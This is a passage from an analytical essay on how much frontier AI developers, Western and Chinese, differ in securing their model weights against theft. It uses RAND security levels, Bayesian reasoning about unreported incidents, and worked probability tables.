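This can reverse the direction in which a reported incident should move the estimate. Suppose contractor misuse at Cedar is still twice as likely at SL2 (30 per cent) as at SL3 (15 per cent), but an SL2 company detects and publishes only a third of such incidents, while an SL3 company does so for four fifths. The chance of a report is then 10 per cent at SL2 and 12 per cent at SL3. After a report, the assessor should lower the chance that Cedar is at SL2 from 60 to 56 per cent, whereas the naive calculation raised it to 75 per cent.

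Anthropic has more known incidents than any other developer, and it published many of them itself, including a filter failure that nobody outside the company had noticed. Thezvi praises Anthropic's August report for revealing alarming things that the company did not have to disclose, but warns that this is reassuring only if it has not left out the worst. The record is incomplete. Casar complained that Anthropic had not answered questions about how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year, or which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

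A fairer comparison uses only incidents that would have become public whatever the company wanted. That leaves Anthropic with the two March exposures and the vendor breach, OpenAI with the messaging intrusion and the Hugging Face incident, xAI with two leaked keys, and Google with a criminal case. Even these counts depend on where journalists and security researchers look. For example, outsiders found the exposed database of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, when public interest in the company was at its height. With so few cases, the differences between the counts are not evidence of differences in security. Only xAI's slow response suggests that one company is a level below the others, and a single slow response is weak evidence. Mandatory incident reporting would reduce the disclosure bias but would still miss thefts that companies have not noticed.

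### No confirmed theft of frontier weights

Nobody has publicly confirmed that an attacker stole a closed frontier model's weights from its developer's own systems. How reassuring this is depends on the chance that a theft would have become public, which can be called *q*. If an assessor starts with probability *p* that one theft has taken place, then after hearing of none the probability is

*p*(1 − *q*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)].

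The table starts from *p* = 50 per cent. The last column gives the number of independent thefts needed for a 95 per cent probability that at least one has become public.

| Chance that a theft becomes public (*q*) | Chance of a theft, given public silence | Thefts needed for a 95% chance of hearing of one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 59 |
| 10% | 47% | 29 |
| 50% | 33% | 5 |
| 90% | 9% | 2 |

For a skilled state, a *q* of 10 per cent is, if anything, too high. Spy agencies have strong reasons to keep quiet, and many of RAND's experts said that most top-level state attacks they knew of had stayed secret. At that value, the absence of public reports lowers the probability of a theft only from 50 to 47 per cent. Even if states had stolen frontier weights ten times, there would be a 35 per cent chance that none of the thefts had become public.

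The effect on a placement is smaller still. Suppose Cedar's chance of losing its weights to a state over three years is 60 per cent at SL2 and 30 per cent at SL3. With *q* at 10 per cent, three years without a confirmed theft lower the probability that Cedar is at SL2 from 60 to 59 per cent. If every theft became public, the same three years would lower it to 46 per cent.

A lack of reported intrusions is weaker evidence that none occurred when the period is recent, because news of an intrusion takes time to emerge. The public learned of the messaging intrusion at OpenAI about 15 months after the company told its staff. With a similar delay, a theft that a developer discovered in October 2025 would still be secret today.

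Thefts by criminals are more likely to become public than thefts by states, because a gang has to demand a ransom or find a buyer to make money from stolen weights. The leakers of the Meta and Mistral models also exposed the leaks by posting the weights. Suppose that *q*, the probability that a theft becomes public, is 70 per cent for gangs, and that a gang would have succeeded with 40 per cent probability at SL2 and 15 per cent at SL3. The absence of any known theft then lowers the chance that Cedar is at SL2 from 60 to 55 per cent. This calculation assumes that gangs have tried. If they have preferred easier victims, such as hospitals, the reduction should be even smaller. The public record is therefore weak evidence that developers can stop criminals, and almost no evidence that any developer could stop a state.

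## What is known about Chinese developers

Most of the frontier developers that nobody has placed on RAND's scale are Chinese. The one published figure is Dean's zero for the leading Chinese developer at the end of 2024, which Dean inferred from incentives. The evidence since then includes one well-documented lapse and many reports of travel limits on staff, but almost nothing about how any Chinese company guards its weights. Developers of many Chinese models publish the weights, so they don't need to guard them.

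### Models with secrets to protect

A security level describes how well a company can protect its model weights from theft, so it has no meaning for weights that anyone can download. Thiergart left such models out of her estimates for this reason, calling them "a whole other situation" in her talk *Security*. In *Securing AI from exfiltration*, multipliercg blurs the distinction between open and poorly secured models by describing most known frontier Chinese models as "completely open weight and unprotected". Publishing a model is a business decision and doesn't show whether the company could have kept the weights secret.

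A security level can still apply to closed models and to models not yet released. Alibaba and ByteDance are the clearest examples of Chinese developers whose flagship models are closed.

| Developer | Recent flagship | Weights | What a level would apply to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | Closed | The flagship and its successors |
| ByteDance | Seed 2.1 Pro, June 2026 | Closed | The flagship and a much larger model in preparation |
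| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Published after about two weeks | Models before release |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | GLM-5, February 2026 | Published | Models before release |
| DeepSeek | V4 series | Published | Models before release |

In August, Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish its weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*). Within a few months, it had launched Qwen4-Max, whose weights it is keeping closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The older evidence about Alibaba therefore dates from when the company had much less to protect.

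ByteDance offered its Seed 2.0 models through its own app and API (TechNode, 2026), and a catalogue entry lists its next flagship, Seed 2.1 Pro, as proprietary (LLM Reference, 2026). ByteDance has published a smaller model with 36 billion parameters. Its flagships are easy to overlook in surveys of Chinese AI. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, omits ByteDance from its list of seven leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai.

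Developers that publish their weights sometimes keep them secret for only a short time. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). TechNode reported the release of the weights on 5 November (*Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). A thief who copied the weights on launch day would have had them less than two weeks before everyone else. A thief who copied them before launch could have gained more time, because a developer has usable weights while it is still testing a model. Moonshot has not said how long it tested this one.

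Free Chinese models also reduce the value of stealing closed ones. When K3.1 Pro came out, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max scored 48.5, according to figures relayed by Stan. A criminal who wants an agent for command-line work would therefore do better to download Kimi K3.1 than to steal Qwen4-Max, although Qwen4-Max did better on some other coding tests.

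### Frameworks and promises

No Chinese developer is known to have published anything like Anthropic's list of controls. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have published no safety framework. Of the three, only Z.ai answered the institute's survey. Reviewers credited Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" and noted that Alibaba divides safety work between the Qwen team and a separate company-wide security team. Both points are mildly encouraging, but none of the index's 37 indicators is about weight security.

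Among Chinese developers, Z.ai has made the most direct security promise. In May 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, agreeing to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for proprietary and unreleased model weights. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of commitments that covers the security of AI infrastructure. Neither document specifies which controls a company must have or which attackers it must stop. An assessor can conclude that Z.ai knows about the problem, but can't estimate how secure the company is from these commitments alone.

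### The Multi-Level Protection Scheme

Chinese companies also have legal duties that Western assessors rarely discuss. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to follow the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, which sorts computer systems into five levels. The operator proposes a level based on the harm that would result if someone damaged or broke into the system. Operators must register systems at Level 2 or above with the police, and a licensed firm must assess systems at Level 3 or above, normally once a year.

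The scheme's baseline standard, revised in 2019, also describes the attacker that each level should withstand.

| Scheme level | Harm if the system is compromised | Attacker in the baseline standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited harm to people or organisations | An individual with very few resources |
| 2 | Serious harm to them, or some harm to public order | A small outside group with few resources |
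| 3 | Serious harm to public order, or some harm to national security | An organised group with fairly rich resources |
| 4 | Extremely serious harm to public order, or serious harm to national security | A hostile state-level organisation with rich resources |
| 5 | Extremely serious harm to national security | Not published |

The Chinese levels in the last column are based on how important a system is. A system gets Level 3 because a break-in would do serious damage, and the operator then has to install the matching controls. RAND's levels are based on what the protection can stop. This is the main reason Level 3 is not equivalent to SL3, or Level 4 to SL4, although the two scales look similar.

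The controls also differ. At Level 3, the Chinese standard requires two-factor authentication, separate administrators for operations, security and auditing, separate network zones, centralized log analysis, and off-site backups. Much of this overlaps with SL1 and SL2, and some of it with SL3. But backups, which protect against loss, also create another copy of the weights that could be stolen. The standard was written for government offices, banks and websites, and it has no equivalent to RAND's rules for tracking every copy of the weights or limiting how fast they can be transferred out.

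A certificate also covers one system, which may not be the one that holds the weights. Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud advertise Level 3 for their public clouds and Level 4 for their financial clouds. These certificates are good evidence of a working security department, but a research cluster at the same company could have weaker protection. Like Western cloud companies, Chinese ones also hold international audit certificates such as ISO 27001, which have the same limits in China as in the West.

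A Level 3 certificate that covered the machines holding a developer's weights would make SL1 very likely and SL2 plausible. A legal duty without a certificate is much weaker evidence, since a company may not comply.

### DeepSeek's open database

DeepSeek was already subject to the law in January 2025, when Wiz, a cloud security firm, found one of its databases open to the internet without a password. Wiz's researchers listed about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses, most of them harmless. They then checked less common ports and found two open ones that led to a ClickHouse database, which companies often use to store logs. The search took minutes, and anyone with a web browser could have run commands on the database.

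One table held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January. They contained users' chats, secret keys for DeepSeek's API, the names of internal folders, and details of how its services worked. Wiz did not list model weights among the exposed material. It warned that, depending on the database's settings, an attacker might also have been able to read passwords and other files on the server, but for ethical reasons it didn't test this. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported the exposure.

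An amateur, the kind of attacker SL1 should stop, could have made the same discovery. If such a lapse is three times as likely at SL1 as at SL2, an assessor who started from even odds between the two should have moved to a 75 per cent chance of SL1. But the database belonged to the chat service, and nobody has shown that it offered a route to the systems where DeepSeek trained its models. DeepSeek had also just published the weights of its two best-known models, V3 and R1, so a thief would have gained nothing by reaching them.

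The evidence is also almost two years old. DeepSeek was then a small company that had suddenly become world-famous, and it has since had time to hire security staff. It also responded faster than xAI, which left a leaked key working for two months. The lapse makes it more likely that DeepSeek was at SL1 in early 2025, but it is only weak evidence that the company is at SL1 today, and it is no evidence about Alibaba or ByteDance.

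### Passports and exit bans

Reports on staff travel are more recent and cover more companies. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* cites insiders who say that DeepSeek employees who work on models had to hand in their passports. It was unclear whether the company or the state had ordered this. Officials in Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek's parent company is based, were also screening investors before they could meet its managers.

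The controls had spread by May 2026, when Bloomberg reported that people in "advanced AI work" at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to go abroad. According to Fortune (2026), the limits applied to founders, researchers and executives, but it was unclear whether coverage depended on seniority or role. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that engineers were handing their passports to their employers.

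By September some employees' families also needed approval to travel, even for short trips, according to another Bloomberg story cited by Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site. Newtalk reports that this was not a blanket ban and might not apply to every restricted employee's family. New national rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people who break export or technology controls and endanger China's industrial or technological security.

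These measures mainly protect what researchers know, which RAND rates on a separate scale from weights. An engineer who cannot travel to a conference in San Francisco is harder for a rival to recruit and for a foreign agent to approach in person, but can still copy a weight file to a drive in Hangzhou or send it over the internet.

A travel limit therefore gives a little protection from insiders and none from hackers. It doesn't replace RAND's SL3 measures against insiders, and may even increase the insider risk if researchers resent it. The reports are better evidence of the government's priorities than of the company's security. Officials who control the travel of a researcher's children probably care about the company's computers too, and may have pressed it to secure them, though no public report describes what they asked for.

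### Computers abroad

American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy, and some developers have responded by renting computers in other countries. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres to get access to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek was an exception because it had built up a stock of Nvidia chips in China.

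A developer that trains models abroad depends on the data center operator's security, just as Anthropic depends on that of its cloud providers. The Chinese protection scheme applies to networks in mainland China, so a certificate for Alibaba's domestic cloud is not evidence of how secure a leased data center hall in Malaysia is.

In an extreme case reported by the Wall Street Journal in June 2025, four engineers from a Chinese company flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase of 15 hard drives full of training data. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and bring it home. If they carried the finished weights back the same way, the company was below SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers. The newspaper did not name the company, so the story is evidence that such practices exist in the industry but doesn't justify lowering any particular developer's placement.

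### The case for SL1 or SL2

The case for a low placement is strongest for the start-ups, because a company short of computing power will usually spend extra money on chips rather than security. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai face tighter limits on computing power and other resources than Alibaba does. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

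A developer that plans to publish its weights within two weeks of launch also has little commercial reason to protect them at SL3. The controls that separate SL3 from SL2 slow researchers down every day, and they would keep the weights secret for only a short period. The developer could reasonably decide to protect its customers' data and its training methods, and leave the weights with ordinary office security.

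The known facts, including DeepSeek's open database and the absence of published frameworks, are consistent with this. Under the weakest-area rule, a start-up would also need good control over its staff, suppliers and rented computers to reach SL2, and there is no public evidence of good control over any of them. These companies are most plausibly at SL1 or SL2. SL2 is perhaps slightly more likely for Z.ai, given what it told the Future of Life Institute.

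The best evidence of weak security at the large groups is an incident at ByteDance. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It denied online claims of enormous damage and said that its commercial models were unaffected. An intern who can sabotage a training run has considerable access to research systems. Sabotage is different from theft, but SL3 requires a company to stop insiders, and ByteDance did not stop this intern.

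### The case for parity

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have defended some of the world's largest consumer services for years. Criminals attack shops and payment systems every day for money, so these companies needed professional security departments long before they trained language models. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that Alibaba also has an extensive cloud business, so it has less need to trust outside technicians when it trains at home. The same argument supports placing Google higher.

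Chinese developers' staff have the necessary security skills. Tencent's Keen Security Lab took remote control of a Tesla's brakes in 2016, and Chinese teams regularly won the hacking contest Pwn2Own until their government stopped them from attending in 2018. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, one of the most serious software flaws of the past decade.

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle either. Bloomberg reported that ByteDance's management was considering capital spending of $70 billion for 2026 and $100 billion for 2027, according to *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026), a Chinese account of a talk by Zhu Wenjia, a leader of the company's AI team, Seed. One per cent of the 2026 figure would be $700 million. In the talk, Zhu said that Seed had decided against distilling other companies' models, partly because a team that copies never learns how to build on its own.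 Paying for original research gives ByteDance more reason to protect the results.

The level of security needed to match OpenAI and Anthropic is also fairly low, since both are probably at or just below SL3. Anthropic built its security from almost nothing in about four years, so it would be odd if Alibaba, with two decades of practice, could not do as well.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a company with good security overall also protects its model weights well. A company can run an excellent payment system and still let hundreds of researchers copy checkpoints, as the intern's access at ByteDance suggests. Alibaba published its flagship models until recently, so it may not have needed strict controls on its research clusters before 2026. SL2 or SL3 is a reasonable estimate for both companies. SL3 is slightly more plausible for ByteDance because it has kept its flagship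 models closed for longer, but the intern case is a reason not to rank it above Alibaba.

### Silence in English

Western readers can find almost no information about how Chinese developers protect their model weights. This is evidence that the developers lack such controls only to the extent that a well-protected company would have disclosed them.

Suppose a Western developer has a 70 per cent chance of publishing a detailed account of its weight security if it is at SL2, and a 30 per cent chance if it is at SL1. Suppose the chances that a Chinese developer publishes one in English are 5 and 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two companies is realistic. If an assessor starts by thinking each company is equally likely to be at SL1 or SL2 and then finds no such account, the probability of SL1 rises to 70 per cent for the Western company but only 51 per cent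 for the Chinese one.

Chinese developers have several reasons to say little publicly about their security. Most of their regulators and many of their customers read Chinese and ask for domestic certificates. California's disclosure law and the European code have pushed Western companies to publish, while the Chinese system collects similar information privately. ByteDance has also said little about its work in general. Seed's management had not set out its technical thinking to outsiders before the December 2026 talk that 邓 and 张 describe, so it is unsurprising that the team had not explained how it protects its models.

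The lack of public incident reports is even less informative. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and have restricted what researchers may publish before a fix exists. When Alibaba Cloud told the American maintainers of Log4j about the Log4Shell flaw before it told the ministry, the ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months. Security researchers in China have good reason to be careful about what they disclose. Foreign researchers can still scan Chinese systems from outside, as Wiz did, but they rarely see internal ones.

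Chinese-language sources reduce the uncertainty only a little. They reveal more than English ones about budgets, organisation and certificates, which makes the large groups look stronger, but they do not list the weight controls of any company discussed here. Some companies outside China have been silent too, such as xAI and Mistral, which did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey either.

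### Different spies

RAND's levels describe an attacker's resources, whatever its nationality. China is the state that officials most worry will attack Western developers, while Chinese developers have more to fear from the United States and its allies, whose agencies belong in RAND's top classes. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had broken into the network of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and copied source code for its products.

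The Chinese and American governments now accuse each other of stealing AI capabilities, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Their motives for stealing them probably differ. China's developers are still behind the American leaders, as Zhu conceded about ByteDance, so weights stolen from an American company could save them years of work. An American agency would learn less about building models from a Chinese flagship model, but might want to know what the model can do for the Chinese military or how to sabotage it. For those purposes it would need that particular model, even if a better one were available for public download.

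A developer's security also depends on where it trains its models and who supplies it. A Chinese developer that trains in Malaysia on American chips gives American agencies more opportunities than one that trains in Hangzhou on Huawei chips. A Western developer whose chips and staff come from allied countries is less exposed to China through those routes, but still has some exposure.

The Chinese state has less need to steal weights from Chinese developers. Remler notes that a 2017 law requires every Chinese organisation and citizen to support intelligence work, and that rules from 2022 and 2023 give authorities access to training data and model parameters. If officials take copies of closed weights, the developer can't control how well the government protects them. No public evidence shows how often officials have used these powers to obtain weights.

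Two developers at SL2 can face quite different odds of losing their weights to a state, because a developer's security level doesn't depend on how often states try to steal its weights. An American or Chinese company at SL2 would probably fail to stop a standard operation by the other country's government, but one government may try more often than the other.

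## Is the gap one level or several?

The gap is at most the highest plausible level for the best developer minus the lowest plausible level for the worst. OpenAI and Anthropic are probably at or just below SL3, and SL1 is a sensible minimum for any company that can train a frontier model. The upper bound is therefore two levels, and a gap of three would require a developer at SL4.

A frontier developer would have to be remarkably careless to stay below SL1 for long, because RAND's SL1 list includes ordinary measures such as single sign-on and commercial network security products. If Dean's score of 0 for the leading Chinese developer is right, however, the gap is three levels even with nobody above SL3. DeepSeek's open database shows that a company can get even the basics wrong, though that system had no known route to the weights.

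### Could Google be at SL4?

The reviews in the Financial Times covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google could be a level above them. It already does several things on RAND's SL4 list. RAND calls for a security team that can find unknown software flaws itself and has experience with intelligence agencies. Google has had a team hunting for such flaws, Project Zero, since 2014, and has been defending itself against state hackers for even longer. RAND also calls for hardware to enforce the critical protections, which may mean changing how data centres work. Google owns its data centres, so it could make those changes itself.

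Google's policy suggests that it has not reached SL4. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) recommends SL4 only for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities. For models that give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, Google now recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks and dedicated insider-risk teams. Google accepts that states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but says that the benefits of higher security probably don't justify the harm to innovation. RAND expects a company at SL4 to put leak prevention before other organisational goals, so a company that reasons as Google does has probably not implemented SL4.

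These recommendations are minimums for the whole field, and Google says its own security "may commonly exceed" them. Google may also protect Gemini well for reasons unrelated to AI policy, since it already has to protect Gmail and its search engine. That makes SL3 quite plausible. SL4 is a much bigger step, because its long list of measures includes source-code audits of hardware and occasional tests of employees' integrity. A company is unlikely to have all of these just because its corporate security is good, and the fact that an engineer copied files for 19 months is a bad sign for the measures that concern staff. A 5 per cent chance that Google is at SL4 seems about right, though 10 per cent would also be reasonable.

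### A worked example

To estimate how likely each gap is, and not just the upper bound, an assessor has to assign probabilities to the levels of the best- and worst-protected developers. The probabilities below are invented, though they roughly fit the evidence on both. Each cell is the product of its row and column probabilities, which assumes that the two levels are independent.

| | Worst at SL1 (45%) | Worst at SL2 (45%) | Worst at SL3 (10%) |
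|---|---|---|---|
| Best at SL2 (35%) | Gap of 1: 15.75% | Gap of 0: 15.75% | Gap of −1: 3.5% |
| Best at SL3 (60%) | Gap of 2: 27% | Gap of 1: 27% | Gap of 0: 6% |
| Best at SL4 (5%) | Gap of 3: 2.25% | Gap of 2: 2.25% | Gap of 1: 0.5% |

Adding up the cells gives a 21.75 per cent chance of no gap, 43.25 per cent for one level, 29.25 per cent for two and 2.25 per cent for three. One level is the most likely answer, but its probability is below half. The chance of two or more levels is 31.5 per cent.

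The remaining 3.5 per cent is the chance of a gap below zero. The gap between the best and the worst developer cannot be negative, so a negative result means that the assessor ranked the two companies the wrong way round, with the supposed leader at SL2 and the supposed laggard at SL3. They are still one level apart, so the chance of a gap of exactly one level, including this case, is 46.75 per cent.

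A three-level gap requires one developer to be at SL4 and another at SL1, and each of these is unlikely or uncertain. Doubling the chance of SL4 to 10 per cent would raise the chance of a three-level gap only to 4.5 per cent. Disagreement about Google therefore affects the estimate far less than disagreement about whether the worst developer is at SL1 or SL2.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

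The errors in the two companies' scores are probably not independent, because the same assessor judges both. Suppose one company is truly at level 3.2 and another at 1.9, a difference of 1.3. An assessor who is half a level too strict scores them at 2.7 and 1.4, and the difference is still 1.3. General strictness therefore doesn't change the gap, except when scores are given in whole levels and it moves one company across a boundary but not the other.

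Errors caused by unequal disclosure do not cancel when one company's score is subtracted from the other's. Suppose the same assessor is fair in general but scores the first company 0.3 of a level too high because it publishes a lot, and the second 0.4 too low because it publishes nothing. The scores become 3.5 and 1.5, and the gap grows from 1.3 to 2.0 levels. More than a third of the measured gap then comes from differences in how much the companies publish.

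The effect on the worked example is large. In the table, each developer's probabilities stay the same, and only how the errors relate to each other changes.

| How the errors relate | Below zero | Zero | One | Two | Three | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully together | 0% | 5% | 85% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Independent | 3.5% | 21.75% | 43.25% | 29.25% | 2.25% | 31.5% |
| Fully opposed | 10% | 25% | 20% | 40% | 5% | 45% |

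The assessor's errors for the two companies go in the same direction when the main doubt applies to every company, such as how often a company must defeat a gang's attacks to count as "likely" to stop it. A lenient reading raises both companies' levels and a strict one lowers both, so the gap stays close to one level either way.

When the main doubt is how much to trust disclosure, the errors in the two companies' estimates run in opposite directions. If published policies are a good guide to security, the company that publishes a lot is strong and the one that publishes little is weak, so the gap is wide. If they are a poor guide, the two may be level or even in reverse order. The average gap is 1.05 levels in all three rows, so an assessor who reported only the average would hide how the rows differ.

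Real assessments contain both kinds of error. Most of the error should be shared when comparing OpenAI and Anthropic, which have similar policies and probably had the same reviewers, although Anthropic publishes more. Disclosure is the bigger problem when comparing Anthropic with a company that publishes almost nothing, and the 31.5 per cent could then be too low or too high by ten points or more.

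### How noise stretches the range

Random scoring errors make the gap look larger than it is, because the measured gap depends only on the highest and lowest scores. Suppose ten developers have exactly the same security and each is scored with a standard error of half a level, so that about two thirds of the scores fall within half a level of the truth. The highest score will typically be about 0.77 levels too high and the lowest about 0.77 levels too low, so the measured gap will be about 1.5 levels even though the true gap is zero.

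The illusion grows with the number of developers.

| Equally secure developers | Typical apparent range |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 levels |
| 3 | 0.8 levels |
| 6 | 1.3 levels |
| 10 | 1.5 levels |
| 15 | 1.7 levels |

Half a level is not a pessimistic estimate of the error, because even the two companies that outsiders have studied most are described as "at or just below level 3", which covers two levels. If the error were half as large, every range in the table would be half as wide.

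An assessor who knows the size of the error can correct for it, because the variance of the scores (the square of their standard deviation) is roughly the true variance plus the error variance. If ten scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 and the standard error is 0.5, the true standard deviation is √(0.49 − 0.25), or about 0.49. The typical range then falls from 2.2 levels to 1.5. This correction works only for random errors, and no published placement includes a numerical estimate of its error.

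Whole-number levels can also misrepresent the size of the gap. RAND describes its classes of attacker as thresholds along a continuum, so the levels built on them divide a continuous range. Companies at 2.95 and 3.05 are almost identical but count as a whole level apart, while two at 2.05 and 2.95 both count as SL2 despite differing by nearly a full level. The boundaries between levels are also imprecise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company half marks for its quantitative security targets, partly because RAND's "likely" needs a probability.

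When an assessor rounds security levels down, a reported gap of one level could reflect a true difference of anywhere from almost nothing to almost two levels, so on its own it is weak evidence of the gap's true size. A reported gap of two levels is harder to produce by rounding, because it requires a true difference of more than one level.

### Reasons to expect a narrow spread

Frontier developers sell similar products to similar customers and compete for the same researchers, so a safeguard that slows research hurts them all similarly. Google's framework shows how this can lead companies to adopt similar security. Google may accept security below its recommended level if that security matches or exceeds what other developers apply to models with similar capabilities. It may also lower a recommendation when comparable public models have weaker protection. If every developer followed these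 rules, their security levels would converge, probably downwards, since each could point to a laxer rival. But to apply the rules, Google needs to know how well its rivals protect their models, which is also hard for outside assessors to determine.

Sharing cloud providers narrows the gap in building and hardware security, but each developer still manages its own staff and most of its own software.

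American developers have the same difficulty with vetting. In *Security*, Thiergart argues that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that many of its technical staff, perhaps including some in critical positions, are not US citizens. No developer can therefore simply use the government's clearance system to protect itself better than the others against insider risk.

The leaders probably stay close together mainly because the higher levels are so expensive and demanding. RAND warns that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next, and that SL4 requires far greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than SL3. No developer has shown that it can reliably stop state hackers, so SL3 is effectively the upper limit for now. The lower levels are much cheaper, and many of RAND's experts thought that organisations had already put many of those measures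 in place. Most developers should therefore be at SL2 or SL3.

### Reasons to expect a wide one

Some developers are much older than others. Google was founded in 1998, OpenAI in 2015, Anthropic in 2021, and xAI and DeepSeek in 2023. RAND generally advises companies to get one level's controls working well before spending on the next, so a company that started later is likely to be at a lower level. But Anthropic built up its security quickly, and a two- or three-year-old company with enough money and determination could already be at SL2.

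A small developer may have too few security engineers to keep hackers out, but it also has fewer people for a spy to recruit. Dean estimated that in 2024 about 1,000 people at the leading American developer had privileged access to recent secrets, against 200 at the leading Chinese one, and assumed that about 0.5 per cent of the Americans were leaking to the other side. Applying that rate to both companies gives an expected five leakers at the larger and one at the smaller. The chance of at least one leaker is about 99 per cent at the larger company and 63 per cent at the smaller. An assessor who assumes that the smaller company is weaker in every area will therefore overstate the gap.

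Security habits also differ between developers. One company disables a leaked key the same day, while another leaves one working for two months. Thiergart, who deals with these companies, said that some developers were at a "much lower" level but didn't name them. That remark is still the best direct evidence of a wide spread in security levels.

The leaders' own policies may widen the gap further, because they require stronger security as models become more capable. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, and it added stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic's six-week delay, which Johnson reported, also gave the company time for security work. A developer with weaker models reaches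 such thresholds later, if it has set any.

These steps are progress, but probably less than a full level. RAND expects some encryption of weights at SL1 and careful key management at SL2, so encrypting checkpoints does not by itself take OpenAI beyond SL2. Isolating weight storage is one of the SL4 controls, so stricter isolation may be a partial step toward SL4. To reach that level, OpenAI would still need the other SL4 controls and any SL3 controls it lacks.

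The arguments for a narrow spread are strongest at the top of the range, where cost and commercial pressure hold every developer back, while the arguments for a wide one are strongest at the bottom. It can therefore be true both that frontier developers have broadly similar security and that the gap is two levels. If nine developers are at SL3 and one is at SL1, the gap is two levels, but two developers picked at random differ by an average of only 0.4 of a level.

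### Western developers alone, and with Chinese ones

Adding a company to the comparison can widen the true gap but never narrow it, so the gap across all frontier developers is at least as large as the gap among Western ones. The next table keeps the worked example's invented figures for the best developer and uses new ones, also invented, for the worst.

| Developers compared | Worst at SL1 | Worst at SL2 | Worst at SL3 | Chance of a gap of two or more |
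|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western only | 20% | 60% | 20% | 16% |
| Western, Alibaba and ByteDance | 25% | 60% | 15% | 19% |
| All of these plus DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai | 45% | 45% | 10% | 31.5% |

The best estimate of the gap among Western developers is one level. The weakest is probably one of the companies that disclose little, such as xAI or Mistral, and such a company could easily be at SL2. A two-level gap would require one of them to be at SL1, and there is little evidence for that beyond one slow response and Thiergart's unnamed laggards.

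Among developers that currently keep their flagship weights closed, the gap is probably one level, whether or not the comparison includes Alibaba and ByteDance. Both Chinese companies keep their flagship weights closed and are most plausibly at SL2 or SL3, the same range as the Western companies.

The result depends mainly on the three Chinese start-ups, and the last row may overstate their security. If there is a 25 per cent chance that at least one of the other companies is at SL1, and each start-up independently has a 10 per cent chance of being there, the chance that at least one company is at SL1 is 45 per cent. If each start-up's chance is 30 per cent, the total rises to 74 per cent and the chance of a gap of two or more levels rises to about one half. Start-ups with similar budgets and habits probably share strengths and weaknesses, which would lower these totals somewhat. Even so,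 an assessor who finds the case for SL1 at the start-ups persuasive should regard a two-level gap as about as likely as a one-level gap.

Part of any apparent widening of the gap would be an artefact. Even if all eleven developers were equally secure, random error would produce a typical range of 1.6 levels across them, compared with 1.3 across the six Western developers. The Chinese companies also publish less in English, so an assessor who treats a lack of published information as a sign of weak security will rate them even lower.

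A gap that comes from the start-ups also matters less to most thieves, because the weak security applies mainly to models that will soon be free. If a start-up kept its next flagship model closed, as Alibaba did, the same weak security would matter a great deal.

### What one or two levels mean for an attacker

Security levels are easier to compare by the effort a thief would need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the staff, time and budget that RAND assigns to each class of attacker, which give a rough estimate of labour if "several" weeks or months means four. The table shows the weakest class of attacker that a company at each level would not reliably stop.

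| Company's level | Weakest class likely to get through | Labour | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Individual professional hacker (OC2) | About 1 person-month | Up to $10,000 |
| SL2 | Crime syndicate (OC3) | About 40 person-months | Up to $1 million |
| SL3 | Standard state operation (OC4) | About 1,200 person-months | Up to $10 million |

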